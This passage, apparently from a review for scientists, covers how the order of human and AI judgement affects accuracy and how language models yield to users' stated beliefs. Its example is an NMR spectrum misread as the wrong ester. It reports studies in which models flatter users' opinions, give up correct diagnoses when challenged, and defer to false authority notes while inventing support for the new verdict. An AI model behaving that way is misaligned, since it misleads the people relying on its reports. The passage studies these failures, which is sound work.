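The final readings matched the classifier on 91% of findings in the model-first group and 89% in the human-first group. The gap looks small partly because 93% of the findings were absent, so most of the agreement was easy. Among flagged findings, the model-first group reported 71% as present and the human-first group 65%.

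Comparing findings just below and just above the 60% threshold isolates the effect of the flag. A finding the classifier rated at 58% had no flag and one rated at 61% did, although the X-rays probably differed little. Model-first radiologists reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 points. Human-first radiologists reported 25% and 40%, a jump of 15 points. In a regression across all findings, the jumps were 24 and 11 points, and the difference between the two jumps is statistically reliable.

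The flags had much less influence on the reporting of critical findings, those that needed immediate care. When the classifier flagged a critical finding, the two groups reported it about equally often (67% and 65%), whereas the rates for other flagged findings were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the results, but their explanation, that radiologists took more care over critical findings, is plausible. They also mention an earlier experiment of Fogliato's with lay participants, which detected no anchoring.

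*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of deliberately wrong advice. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain each judged three criminal cases. They read seven witness testimonies that all pointed the same way, and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system also gave a rating, which fitted the testimonies in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

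One group of 74 judged each case before seeing the AI's rating. The other 76 saw the rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement with the rating off the screen. In the third case, 66% of the human-first group judged correctly, compared with 37% of the model-first group. This shows how much wrong advice lowers accuracy among people who see it first. It doesn't yet show that judging first protects people from wrong advice, because the human-first group had not seen the advice when they gave these answers.

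### When a recorded judgement meets wrong advice

The human-first participants then saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or modify it. The share with a correct verdict fell from 66% to 43%. In the model-first group, 34% had been correct at the equivalent step, but the difference between the groups is not statistically reliable.

Only 10 of the 74 adopted the AI's verdict, and 32 gave the correct one. Since there were three possible ratings, the remaining 32 must have chosen "medium". A chemist who did the same might start with "ethyl acetate, 95% confident", read the model's objection, and change the answer to "one of the two esters".

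In the second experiment, Agudo and colleagues gave 260 people nine cases each, three of them with a wrong AI rating. The testimonies in every case pointed clearly to guilt or innocence, and participants rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the testimonies indicated innocence but the AI's rating indicated guilt, the human-first group gave an average of 18 before seeing the rating, while the model-first group, who had already seen it, gave 28. When the testimonies indicated guilt but the AI's rating indicated innocence, the averages were 80 and 71. But with the wrong ratings on the screen, 31% of the human-first group and 30% of the model-first group gave correct verdicts in all three cases.

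These results count against the idea that recording a judgement first is enough. However, the design may have made resistance look weaker than it would be in a laboratory, because the last step asked participants to confirm or modify the AI's rating, not their own. A chemist who rereads a dated note and asks whether anything in it should change may be less easily swayed by a wrong answer.

AI researchers borrowed from medicine the idea of making people commit to their own judgement first. In medicine, a "cognitive forcing function" is a device, such as a checklist or a diagnostic time-out, that interrupts quick judgement at the moment of decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted such devices to AI advice, drawing partly on an experiment by Green and Chen. In that experiment, people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial,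 and they did best when they made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's. Fogliato and colleagues describe that gain as marginal.

Buçinca and colleagues showed pictures of meals to 199 people recruited online and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it missed the right ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then update, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it.

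When the AI was wrong, people who were shown its suggestion right away picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people using the forcing designs and 49% for people with no AI. The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. Participants using them still followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% without forcing.

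This is the clearest evidence that forcing reduces overreliance, but it doesn't show that recording an answer first causes the reduction. The researchers pooled the three designs and found no reliable differences between them, so a 30-second delay may work as well as a written commitment. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, and participants tended to give lower ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Both results suggest that some scientists would skip the step if nobody required it.

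### Whether the resistance is selective

Another experiment helps test selectivity because it recorded how people responded to each disagreement. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked 86 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. A face-recognition model was right on 92.5% of the pairs. In the model-first condition, participants saw its answer with the photographs. In the human-first condition, they answered on their own, saw the model's answer only if it contradicted theirs, and then answered again.

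The table compares the accuracy of final answers in three of the experiments. The radiology figures cover the findings that experts were most likely to agree on, and the meal figures are for choosing the right ingredient. The face-matching figures, and the meal figures for cases where the advice was right, were calculated from the published results with simple arithmetic.

| Experiment | Advice right: model-first | Advice right: human-first | Advice wrong: model-first | Advice wrong: human-first |
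|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays (Fogliato and colleagues) | 96% | 94% | 62% | 66% |
| Meals, all forcing designs (Buçinca and colleagues) | about 72% | about 67% | 8% | 27% |
| Faces (Kokje and colleagues) | 94% | 96% | 72% | 62% |

For the X-rays, judging first raised accuracy by four points when the advice was wrong and lowered it by two when the advice was right. By the formula above, this improves overall accuracy only if the classifier is right less than two-thirds of the time. This classifier was right on 94% of all findings, so the human-first group resisted wrong advice more than right advice, but not by enough to improve overall accuracy. Over all findings, the model-first group was 91% accurate and the human-first group 90%, a difference too small for the study to detect. The four-point gain is also uncertain because it rests on eight people.

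For the meals, the gain when the advice was wrong was far larger, at 19 points, against a loss of about five when the advice was right. At those rates, judging first would raise overall accuracy with any AI that was right less than about 79% of the time. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time, so the gain and loss nearly cancelled, and overall accuracy was 57% with judging first and 56% without.

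In the face-matching results, people who judged first did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong, which is the opposite of what the argument for human-first work predicts.

The disagreements alone, however, make participants look good at judging when to change their answers. The published percentages correspond to 530 disagreements between participant and model. The participant was right in 192 of these, and participants kept their answer in 84% of those cases. The model was right in the other 338, and participants kept their wrong answer in 41% of them. Seeing the model's answer therefore led to 200 corrections and only 31 new errors.

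But in another 66 cases the participant's first answer matched the model's error, so the participant saw no contradiction and did not look again. These shared errors outnumbered the 31 cases in which the model talked someone out of a right answer. Kokje and colleagues report that the human-first condition does better on wrong advice when these cases are excluded. But that comparison seems unfair because it removes people's unaided errors from one condition and leaves them in the other. The result for wrong advice also rests on only nine pairs of faces, so a few difficult photographs could have produced it. Overall accuracy was 93.2% for human-first and 92.3% for model-first, which is not a reliable difference.

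The best evidence that judging first makes people more selective about advice comes from a study of physicians. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (Yin, Ngiam and colleagues, 2025) compared AI advice given after an initial diagnosis, advice given together with the clinical information, and no advice. Diagnoses were best when the advice came afterwards and worst with no advice. Physicians who had diagnosed first were better at telling right advice from wrong, and they benefited more from good advice that contradicted their diagnosis.

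Yin and colleagues attribute this to the physicians processing the clinical information more thoroughly and engaging more actively with the AI's reasoning. The second reason may explain why the veterinary radiologists did not benefit in the same way. Many of them spent little time on the classifier's output after making their own reading, and that output contained no reasoning. The physicians also thought aloud, which is closer to writing down reasons than to choosing an answer from a menu.

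### Physicians with a language model

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the method because the advice came from a conversation with a language model. Seventy American physicians used a version of GPT-4 with special instructions to work through up to six written cases in an hour. For each case they listed possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Two physicians graded each answer without knowing which group it came from.

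In the model-first group, 27 physicians entered the case and could use the model from the start. In the human-first group, 43 physicians answered using ordinary resources such as PubMed and Google, then gave the model the case and their answers. After reading its reply, they had to keep or revise each answer. The model also produced a table of agreements and disagreements, with comments on each diagnosis. This table was optional for the model-first group.

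| Condition | Cases | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resources only | 146 | 75% |
| Human-first, then the model | 146 | 82% |
| Model-first | 108 | 85% |

Physicians who used the model, whether before or after giving their own answer, scored reliably higher than those using ordinary resources. The 75% baseline comes from the human-first group's own answers before they consulted the model, not from a separate randomised group. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not reliably different from the scores of the physicians who used it.

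The two orders did not differ reliably in overall score. The model-first group was ahead by 3.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points behind to 7.6 ahead, and the trial was designed to detect a difference of about 10 points. The only reliable difference in score between the orders went against judging first. The model-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (*p* = 0.026), but this was a secondary outcome, and Everett and colleagues call the whole trial exploratory.

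Some of that difference may not come from the order in which the physicians judged. In the human-first group, the model had access to the physician's answers and sometimes echoed them, which would have reduced what it added. Six physicians in that group, and none in the other, also departed from the instructions in at least one case. Some pasted in the case without their own answers.

These physicians revised some of their first answers after reading the model's reply, and their score for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The veterinary radiologists changed only 70 of 10,560 readings. The difference could be due to the written critique the physicians received or to the explicit requirement that they revise or keep each answer.

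The trial provides little evidence on whether judging first protects against hallucinations, because the researchers did not compare the orders separately for right and wrong advice. When a model outscores the people it advises, anchoring on its advice will usually help them. However, the 12 cases in which scores fell show that a model's advice can still worsen a judgement that a physician has already recorded.

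### Written reasons as an anchor

The advice in the X-ray, courtroom and face-matching experiments was a flag, a rating or a single word. A language model's advice usually comes with an argument, and several studies suggest that arguments persuade people whether or not the advice is right.

One was a field experiment at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects that address social problems. Experts and non-experts screened entries to its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge with and without AI help. In the Foster School of Business's *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, co-author Léonard Boussioux explains that people were significantly more likely to follow the AI's recommendation when it came with written reasons, especially if it was to reject an entry. AI help improved the screening overall with or without reasons, and Boussioux describes no further improvement from adding them. Reasons may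 therefore make AI advice more persuasive without improving decisions, although screening entries involves subjective judgement and has no answer as definite as a molecular structure.

In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues measured the benefit and harm of AI explanations separately. In 3,855 diagnostic decisions by 257 medical students, explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the AI was wrong. At these rates, explanations improve overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 52% of the time. But they did not help students spot the AI's errors, which is what a reader would most want from them.

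Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite two similar results. In one study, language-model explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. In another, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not undo the harm.

This strengthens the case for chemists to read the spectrum before the model's argument. It also means that most experiments on the order of judgment have tested whether people can resist a fairly weak anchor, such as a red flag beside a finding. Even a chemist who has already written "ethyl acetate" may find "methyl propanoate" with a paragraph about the missing signals harder to resist than a flag.

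### The cost of judging first

The human-first radiologists revised only 5% of the readings on which they and the classifier initially disagreed, which clearly shows the risk that people will defend their own errors.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often the radiologists should have changed their minds. The group's final readings differed from the classifier's on 11% of findings, and the classifier was more accurate (94% to 90%). Each finding was either present or absent, so exactly one side was right in each disagreement. The disagreements in which the classifier was right must therefore make up about 7.5% of all findings, and those in which the radiologists were right about 3.5%. This means the classifier was right in roughly two-thirds of the remaining disagreements, as judged by the earlier readers' majority vote.

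Judging first also seems to have made radiologists less likely to treat disagreement with the classifier as a warning. When they reported a finding that the classifier had not flagged, the model-first group wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time and the human-first group 6%. The model-first group found the classifier useful on 36% of images, compared with 17% for the human-first group. These differences are uncertain because the groups were small, but they are consistent with the human-first radiologists having already made up their minds. Both groups spent about 190 seconds per image on average, so the results did not support the common objection that judging first is slower.

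Kokje and colleagues also found that participants who rightly rejected the model's answer felt more confident than those who made errors, but participants who rightly gave up their own answer felt no more confident than those who made errors.

People can give AI advice too little weight even when they don't judge first. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance for this reason. But judging first may also make the advice socially harder to accept. *The Devil's Advocate*, which describes a randomised experiment with 30 experienced specialists in rehabilitation medicine, argues that when AI advice comes late, experts compare it with a judgement they have already made. Contradictions become more obvious, and senior experts may feel that their standing is threatened. A laboratory head who has announced a structure to the group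 before consulting the model is in a similar position, and would find it easier to revise one recorded only in a private note.

### From the clinic to the laboratory

None of these experiments compared the two orders on chemical spectra or other laboratory data. *Anchor-In-The-Loop* (Suffel, 2026) proposes a laboratory experiment that would compare human-first with AI-first work directly, with and without warnings about the AI's accuracy. However, the task is forecasting in an aviation-style setting, and the paper has no results yet.

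Anchoring probably carries over to chemistry. It appeared in trained radiologists as well as in lay people judging court cases, and there is no obvious reason chemists would be exempt. The effect is likely strongest on close calls. Among flagged findings on which experts often disagree, the model-first radiologists reported 73% and the human-first group 64%, while on easier findings the two groups barely differed. A chemist choosing between two structures that fit nearly all the peaks faces that kind of close call.

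The net effect of judging first may be quite different for chemists, because it depends on how often the model is right. The classifiers in the X-ray and face-matching experiments were right more than 90% of the time. The Kimi system of Espejo Morales and colleagues was right on 81% of teaching spectra and 21% of drug-like molecules. If chemists reacted as the veterinary radiologists did, gaining four points on wrong advice and losing two on right advice, they would lose about one point on the teaching spectra and gain nearly three on the drug-like molecules by judging first. This is only an illustration, because people adjust to a model's accuracy. Kokje and colleagues cite earlier work in which people did so without being told what it was.

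Chemists can also check a disagreement in ways that most of these participants could not. A chemist can look up a reference shift, calculate an expected one or run another measurement, whereas a radiologist in the experiment could look at the same X-ray again but not order another image. None of the experiments required people to test each disagreement against independent evidence and write down the result, so they did not test the part of the method most likely to help people resist wrong advice without also resisting correct advice. Fogliato and colleagues suggest a similar requirement for radiologists, who would give written reasons when they disagree with a confident classifier on a critical finding, but they did not test it.

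Most of the experiments scored only the answer, so they also provide little evidence about right answers with false reasons. Everett and colleagues did grade the evidence that physicians cited for and against each diagnosis, and the scores for the two orders differed by less than half a point. One physician in the model-first group noticed that the model had listed a fever for a patient whose recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F. The physician caught the error by checking the claim against the case notes, which a reader can do whether the person or the model judges first.

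## Does the model stay independent after it sees the scientist's reading?

Writing down an interpretation first can limit how much the model influences the scientist, but the scientist may well then paste that interpretation into the prompt and ask whether it is right. Writing it first does nothing to stop it from influencing the model's answer. If the model agrees only because the interpretation was in the prompt, the scientist becomes more confident without learning anything about the sample.

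The C4H8O2 spectrum shows how this could happen. Suppose a chemist heats propanoic acid with methanol to make methyl propanoate, but the sample that reaches the spectrometer is ethyl acetate, a common laboratory solvent, left over from purification. The chemist finds the expected quartet, singlet and triplet and writes down "methyl propanoate" without checking whether 4.14 ppm is a plausible position for the quartet.

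### Three reasons a model might agree

A model given this note could agree with it just because the chemist holds that view, which would be sycophancy. It could also be using context in the ordinary way, since the reaction is real evidence and a human reviewer who knew about it would expect methyl propanoate too. Or it could be anchoring on methyl propanoate because it is the first candidate in the prompt. Changing one thing in the prompt at a time would help tell these explanations apart.

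| Influence | Change to the prompt | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Keep the data and the reaction, but state the opposite opinion | The answer changes with the opinion |
| Use of context | Leave out all opinions, and add or remove the reaction | The answer changes with the reaction |
| Anchoring | Name both esters as candidates, with no opinion, and swap their order | The answer changes with the order |

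Each version needs several runs because answers also change by chance, as o3-mini's did on ChemIQ. Published measurements can also combine the effects of different causes. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) audits a sycophancy benchmark that varies the timing and strength of the user's objection together.

Sycophancy and the use of context may differ only in degree. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on multiple-choice questions they could answer correctly, after adding a statement that backed a wrong option. The models followed the statement more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but far more often still when it came from an apparently credible source. They also followed the user's false belief about as often when told that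 only a private grader would see the answer, which is evidence against the idea that they were seeking approval. Shapira and colleagues conclude that models treat a user's opinion as evidence and give it too much weight. A trained chemist's note deserves some weight, so the model should not ignore it altogether.

Less deferential models may also be harder to correct. On a set of questions where half of the user's suggestions were correct and half were wrong, Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Prompts that told models not to defer to the user lowered adoption of both correct and wrong suggestions. A chemist who picks a less deferential model may therefore find it less likely to accept a correct reference shift.

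Anchoring seems to depend on how the model receives the evidence. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) swapped the order of documents supporting a right and a wrong answer. The order had a detectable effect on nine of ten models when they had to search for evidence, but on only one of ten when they received all the documents in full at the start. The evidence available also differed between the two conditions, so the method of delivery may not explain the whole difference. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) also found that models triaging patients did no better with information beyond the patient's opening complaint. Both results suggest giving the model the whole peak list and any other spectra in one message, although nobody appears to have tested this for structure determination.

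### How clinicians' reasoning changed the models' diagnoses

The most thorough study of this problem comes from medicine, and some of its researchers also ran the physician trial described earlier. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Qwen on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models ran in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before answering. The newest models, such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from 2025.

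Each configuration answered every case 20 times under each of three conditions. In the first, it saw only the case. In the second, it also saw an expert clinician's recommended next steps and list of possible diagnoses, which included the right one. In the third, the list omitted the right diagnosis, and the next steps were ones an inexperienced clinician might suggest. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

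The models' answers still moved towards the clinician's. The share of answers with at least three diagnoses in common with the expert's list rose from 66% to 94%, and for next steps it rose from 20% to 54%. When Lopez and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the answers that physicians had written in the earlier trial, the share with at least three shared diagnoses rose from 8% to 79%. They call this "content steering" and distinguish it from open agreement, because the borrowed items appear as the model's own analysis and the clinician cannot easily spot them.

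Expert input raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 20 percentage points on average, and every configuration improved. Some of that gain is copying, since the expert input listed the right diagnosis. Misleading input lowered the share by 5 points on average, and the drop was statistically reliable in 14 of the 21 configurations. GPT-4o's share fell by 30 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's was essentially unaffected. More reasoning helped GPT-5 and Qwen3 but made no consistent difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

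The five-point average probably understates the risk for the chemist with the wrong ester. The misleading clinician left out the right diagnosis without arguing for a particular wrong one, whereas the chemist argues for a specific wrong structure.

A second experiment was closer to that. After the model had chosen a diagnosis, a simulated clinician argued for a different one. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis if the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong one if the model was right.

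| Model | Gave up a wrong diagnosis for the right one | Gave up the right diagnosis for a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | almost 100% |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 12% | 7% |

GPT-4o's concessions in an argument are almost no evidence of who was right. GPT-5 with reasoning conceded about four times as often to a correct clinician as to a mistaken one, so its concessions are some evidence, but it also rejected most valid corrections. Leaving out the reasons for the wrong diagnosis lowered the rate at which GPT-5 in its non-reasoning mode gave up the right answer from 46% to 17%, but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate from 43% to 74%.

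Lopez and colleagues tested several remedies. The simplest was to add a statement that began "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's input. In the three models tested, this recovered the correct diagnoses lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input. But it did little or nothing for two of the models when the measure was whether the correct diagnosis came first. A chemist identifying a compound usually cares about whether the correct answer comes first.

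Another remedy was to run the same prompt 20 times and keep only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the answers. Without this filter, the models repeated on average 32% of the misleading next steps that reviewers thought could cause death. The filter cut that to 5% and kept 73% of the helpful steps. It can't remove a misleading step that a model repeats in most runs, and GPT-4o did this with 30% of the potentially fatal ones.

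For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend a "model-first" workflow, in which the model gives its own diagnoses before the clinician enters any. This is compatible with human-first work, because the chemist can write down a reading first and leave it out of the prompt. The model's reading is then a blind review.

### Requests that assume the answer

A chemist can also reveal a reading without stating an opinion, for instance by asking the model to explain how the spectrum confirms methyl propanoate. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, studied such requests in medicine. They used 50 pairs of brand and generic names for the same drug and asked models to write as if the two were different drugs, for example to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is acetaminophen. The models could match such names almost perfectly when asked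 directly, so they knew enough to object.

GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied every time. Llama 3 8B complied in 94% of cases, and Llama 3 70B refused in 42%. When the prompt told the models they could refuse, GPT-4 and GPT-4o did so in just over 60% of cases. When it also cued them to recall the facts about the drugs, they refused and gave the correct reason in 94%.

Fine-tuning on 300 examples had a similar effect but also made models refuse some legitimate requests. In a test on cancer drugs, the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini refused all the false requests but complied with only 15 of 20 legitimate ones.

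These models are old. The recall cue is also of limited use to a chemist who has made a mistake because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, someone has to know in advance which fact exposes the false premise. A chemist who thought to ask for the usual shift of a CH2 beside a carbonyl would probably have caught the error already.

Current models still tend to go along with tasks that assume something false. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, tested 18 models on 349 claims about the world. For each claim they varied how strongly the user seemed to believe it, without adding new evidence, and had other models estimate the belief expressed in each prompt and reply as a probability. They then fitted

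logit(*reply*) = *a* + *b* × logit(*prompt*),

where logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)), and multiplied the average slope *b* by 100. A score of 0 means that the user's belief makes no difference. With a score of 20, a model that would express 50% belief to an undecided user would express about 64% to a user who seemed 95% sure.

In ordinary conversation, scores for the leading models in August 2026 ranged from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. When the user assigned a task that assumed the claim was true, scores ranged from 17 to 70, and Fable 5 scored 19. Botas and colleagues counted only tasks where the model clearly should question the claim. None of these tasks involved reading a spectrum, but the gap between conversation and tasks is a good reason to ask whether the data fit methyl propanoate before asking for a write-up that says they do.

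### Models that hold the evidence

The chemist supplies the peak list along with the opinion, so the model can check the opinion against it, but this may not be enough to keep the model independent. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied models that judge other AI systems' work and can use tools to gather evidence. A false note attributed to an authority overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, even when the judge had collected decisive evidence. Some judges checked the work, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Others invented support for the new verdict or stopped checking as soon as they found something that agreed with it.

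In data analysis, too, AI agents assigned opposing prior beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data (*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, 2026). *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) found that a prompt favouring a hypothesis barely changed one coding agent's numerical estimates but made its written conclusions support the hypothesis almost every time. A chemist should therefore check the model's conclusion against its values, because the model could correctly report the quartet at 4.14 ppm and still conclude that the compound is methyl propanoate.

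The model's written reasoning may show that it is bending toward the scientist's reading. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which is about models that interpret images, lists warning signs such as describing a feature in a way that favors the user's wrong belief, or reversing a correct conclusion without citing new evidence. In the ester example, a model might note that 4.14 ppm is high for a CH2 beside a carbonyl and then attribute the difference to the solvent.

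### Four ways to ask

None of these studies compared ways of asking about a spectrum, so the prompts below are untested examples. Each starts with the same data, and a real prompt would also include the solvent.

> Formula C4H8O2. Proton NMR: 4.14 ppm (quartet, 2H), 2.07 ppm (singlet, 3H), 1.27 ppm (triplet, 3H).

A blind review adds only a question.

> Which structures fit these data? For each one, give the signal that fits best and the signal that fits worst.

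A model that has not seen the chemist's reading cannot repeat it. If the chemist's answer is methyl propanoate and the model answers "ethyl acetate", the chemist learns that something needs checking. If the model also answers "methyl propanoate", the agreement does not come from the prompt, though both may have made the same mistake. The model cannot comment on the chemist's reasoning, though, because the prompt does not include it.

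It also lacks information about the reaction. The chemist could add that the sample came from propanoic acid and methanol, but this almost gives away the expected product, which here would be the wrong ester. Asking once without the reaction and once with it would show how much the answer depends on that information.

A model that hasn't seen the scientist's reading can still anchor on its own first idea. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 attributed a singlet at 2.23 ppm to an acetyl group, then moved on to the mass spectrum without testing it.

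An informed review gives the model the chemist's reading and reasons.

> One proposed reading is methyl propanoate, with the quartet and triplet from its ethyl group and the singlet from its OCH3 group. I am not confident in this reasoning. Does each assignment fit the measured shift?

This is the most direct way to find the faulty step. Two assignments are badly off, because the quartet of methyl propanoate should be near 2.3 ppm and its singlet near 3.7 ppm. The drawback is the steering that Lopez and colleagues measured. The statement of uncertainty is included because it reduced that steering in their tests.

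The wording also follows *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same content phrased as questions and as statements. The models showed almost no sycophancy when answering questions and more when responding to statements, especially if the user expressed conviction or began with "I believe". Turning a statement into a question reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. However, the prompts were about debatable matters such as hobbies and relationships, and replies were graded for agreement and flattery, so the results may not apply to questions with a right answer. A chemist who is 95% confident should not claim otherwise, but could leave the confidence out.

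The third option is to ask for the strongest case against the reading.

> The proposed structure is methyl propanoate. Make the strongest case against it. For each objection, cite a signal and the shift you would expect instead. If the data support no objection, say so.

Here the model would fail at its task if it agreed with the chemist, which should help when the chemist's reading is wrong, but the model may also object when the reading is right. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a language model summaries of statistical results and varied the instructions. With a neutral request, the model described a real effect correctly in all 30 runs. When told to be as "brutally critical as possible", it wrongly cast doubt on the effect in 29 of 30 runs, citing reasons such as the sample size.

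That prompt also told the model to focus only on weaknesses, which partly explains the one-sided replies. They are still misleading if the reader takes them as a verdict. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) reports a single, milder case from organic chemistry, in which ChatGPT raised speculative concerns about sound laboratory results but kept its correct yield calculation.

Asking the model for a measured signal and an expected shift lets the chemist check each objection. The chemist can also ask for the case against ethyl acetate and compare the two replies. The model should be able to cite a quartet that is 1.8 ppm out of place only in the case against methyl propanoate. This comparison is also untested.

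The last option begins with the blind review. The chemist then opens a fresh session and gives the model both readings without saying whose they are.

> Two readings of these data conflict. Reading 1 is methyl propanoate, because there is an ethyl group and a separate methyl group. Reading 2 is ethyl acetate, because a CH2 at 4.14 ppm is attached to oxygen. Which signal distinguishes them, and where should it appear for each structure?

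The best support for this option comes from *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025). Kim and Khashabi gave eight models an argument against an answer the model had given, either as the user's next message or side by side with the original answer for the model to judge. When the original answer was right, the models abandoned it in 45% of cases after the user's message and in about 31% when judging side by side. Seven of the eight models were more easily swayed by the user's message. When the user simply asserted that the answer should be something else, without giving an argument, the models abandoned 76% of their correct answers. Kim and Khashabi advise users who want to correct a model to ask for an evaluation in a new session. Their models are old and their questions were multiple-choice, but the comparison is close to the one a chemist would face.

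This option keeps an independent reading and still lets the model examine the chemist's reasons. It takes more time, and the chemist should repeat the second prompt with the readings in the opposite order in case the first one has an advantage. It also requires the two readings to disagree. If the blind review also returns methyl propanoate, the chemist has no competing reading to compare and has to ask which signal would rule the structure out.

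## How well models find errors in a finished analysis

Reviewing a finished analysis is a different task from interpreting a spectrum, because the model decides whether to object to claims that someone has already made. It can miss a wrong claim or object to a right one, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show which error it makes more often.

Researchers therefore use two measures. *Recall* is the share of real errors that the reviewer flags. *Precision* is the share of flags that point to real errors. A reviewer who flagged every line would have perfect recall and very poor precision.

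### Why most flags can be false

Suppose a chemist has assigned 100 NMR signals and five of the assignments are wrong. A model flags 80% of the wrong assignments and 10% of the right ones, or on average 4 of the 5 wrong assignments and 9.5 of the 95 right ones. Its precision is only about 30% (4 of 13.5 flags), although it judges almost 90% of the assignments correctly.

In general, if a share *b* of the claims are wrong, and the reviewer flags a share *r* of the wrong claims (its recall) and a share *f* of the right ones, then

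precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The reviewer is the same throughout the table, and only the number of wrong assignments out of 100 varies. The last column assumes the chemist needs ten minutes to check each flag.

| Wrong assignments | True flags | False flags | Precision | Checking time per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 8 | 67% | 15 minutes |
| 5 | 4 | 9.5 | 30% | 34 minutes |
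| 1 | 0.8 | 9.9 | 7% | 2 hours 14 minutes |

The more careful the chemist, the less likely each flag is to identify a real error. In human-first work the chemist has usually caught the obvious mistakes already, which lowers *b*. It probably also lowers *r*, because the remaining errors are harder to see.

With five wrong assignments, increasing recall from 80% to 100% would raise precision only to 34%, whereas cutting false flags from 10% to 2% of the correct assignments would raise it to 68%.

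The main burden of using a model to find errors is the time the chemist spends checking the issues it raises. According to a *Nature* article quoted in lennxa's *AI Checks Papers for Errors*, two error-checking projects spend between 15 cents and a few dollars per paper. Running the model repeatedly is cheap, but it gives the chemist more issues to check. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that raises ten issues per run and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error each time. After ten runs, somebody has to read about 100 issues to find one such error.

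### The SPOT benchmark

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built a test called SPOT from errors in real papers. They took the errors from withdrawal notices and from comments on PubPeer, a site where readers discuss published work, and kept only those that the papers' own authors had acknowledged. This left 91 errors in 83 papers from ten fields, including 37 errors in equations or proofs, 27 duplicated figures and 18 cases of inconsistent data. Ten models each read every paper, including its figures, eight times and listed the errors they found.

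OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21% and a precision of 6%, or about 16 flags for each known error it found. The scoring counted every flag not on the list of known errors as false, which could understate precision. But when experts read the flags on a handful of the papers, they found only one genuine error missing from the list.

Results also varied between runs. On average, o3 found 18% of the errors in a single run and 38% in at least one of four runs. If every error were equally likely to be found in each run, four runs would have found about 56%, so o3 must have repeatedly missed some errors. Over four runs, it found 63% of the equation and proof errors but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1 was much weaker on equations but found 44% of the duplicated figures.

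Long papers made the task harder. Son and colleagues also tested models on 36 of the errors outside equations and proofs by giving them only the page that contained the error. Recall rose by 13.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 8.5 for o3. Software that retrieves seemingly relevant passages may not be a substitute for supplying the right page. *Not Search, but Scan* (Li et al., 2026) found no significant improvement from such software when 15 models searched whole papers for errors. A chemist may do better by submitting one compound at a time, though the model could then miss contradictions between compounds.

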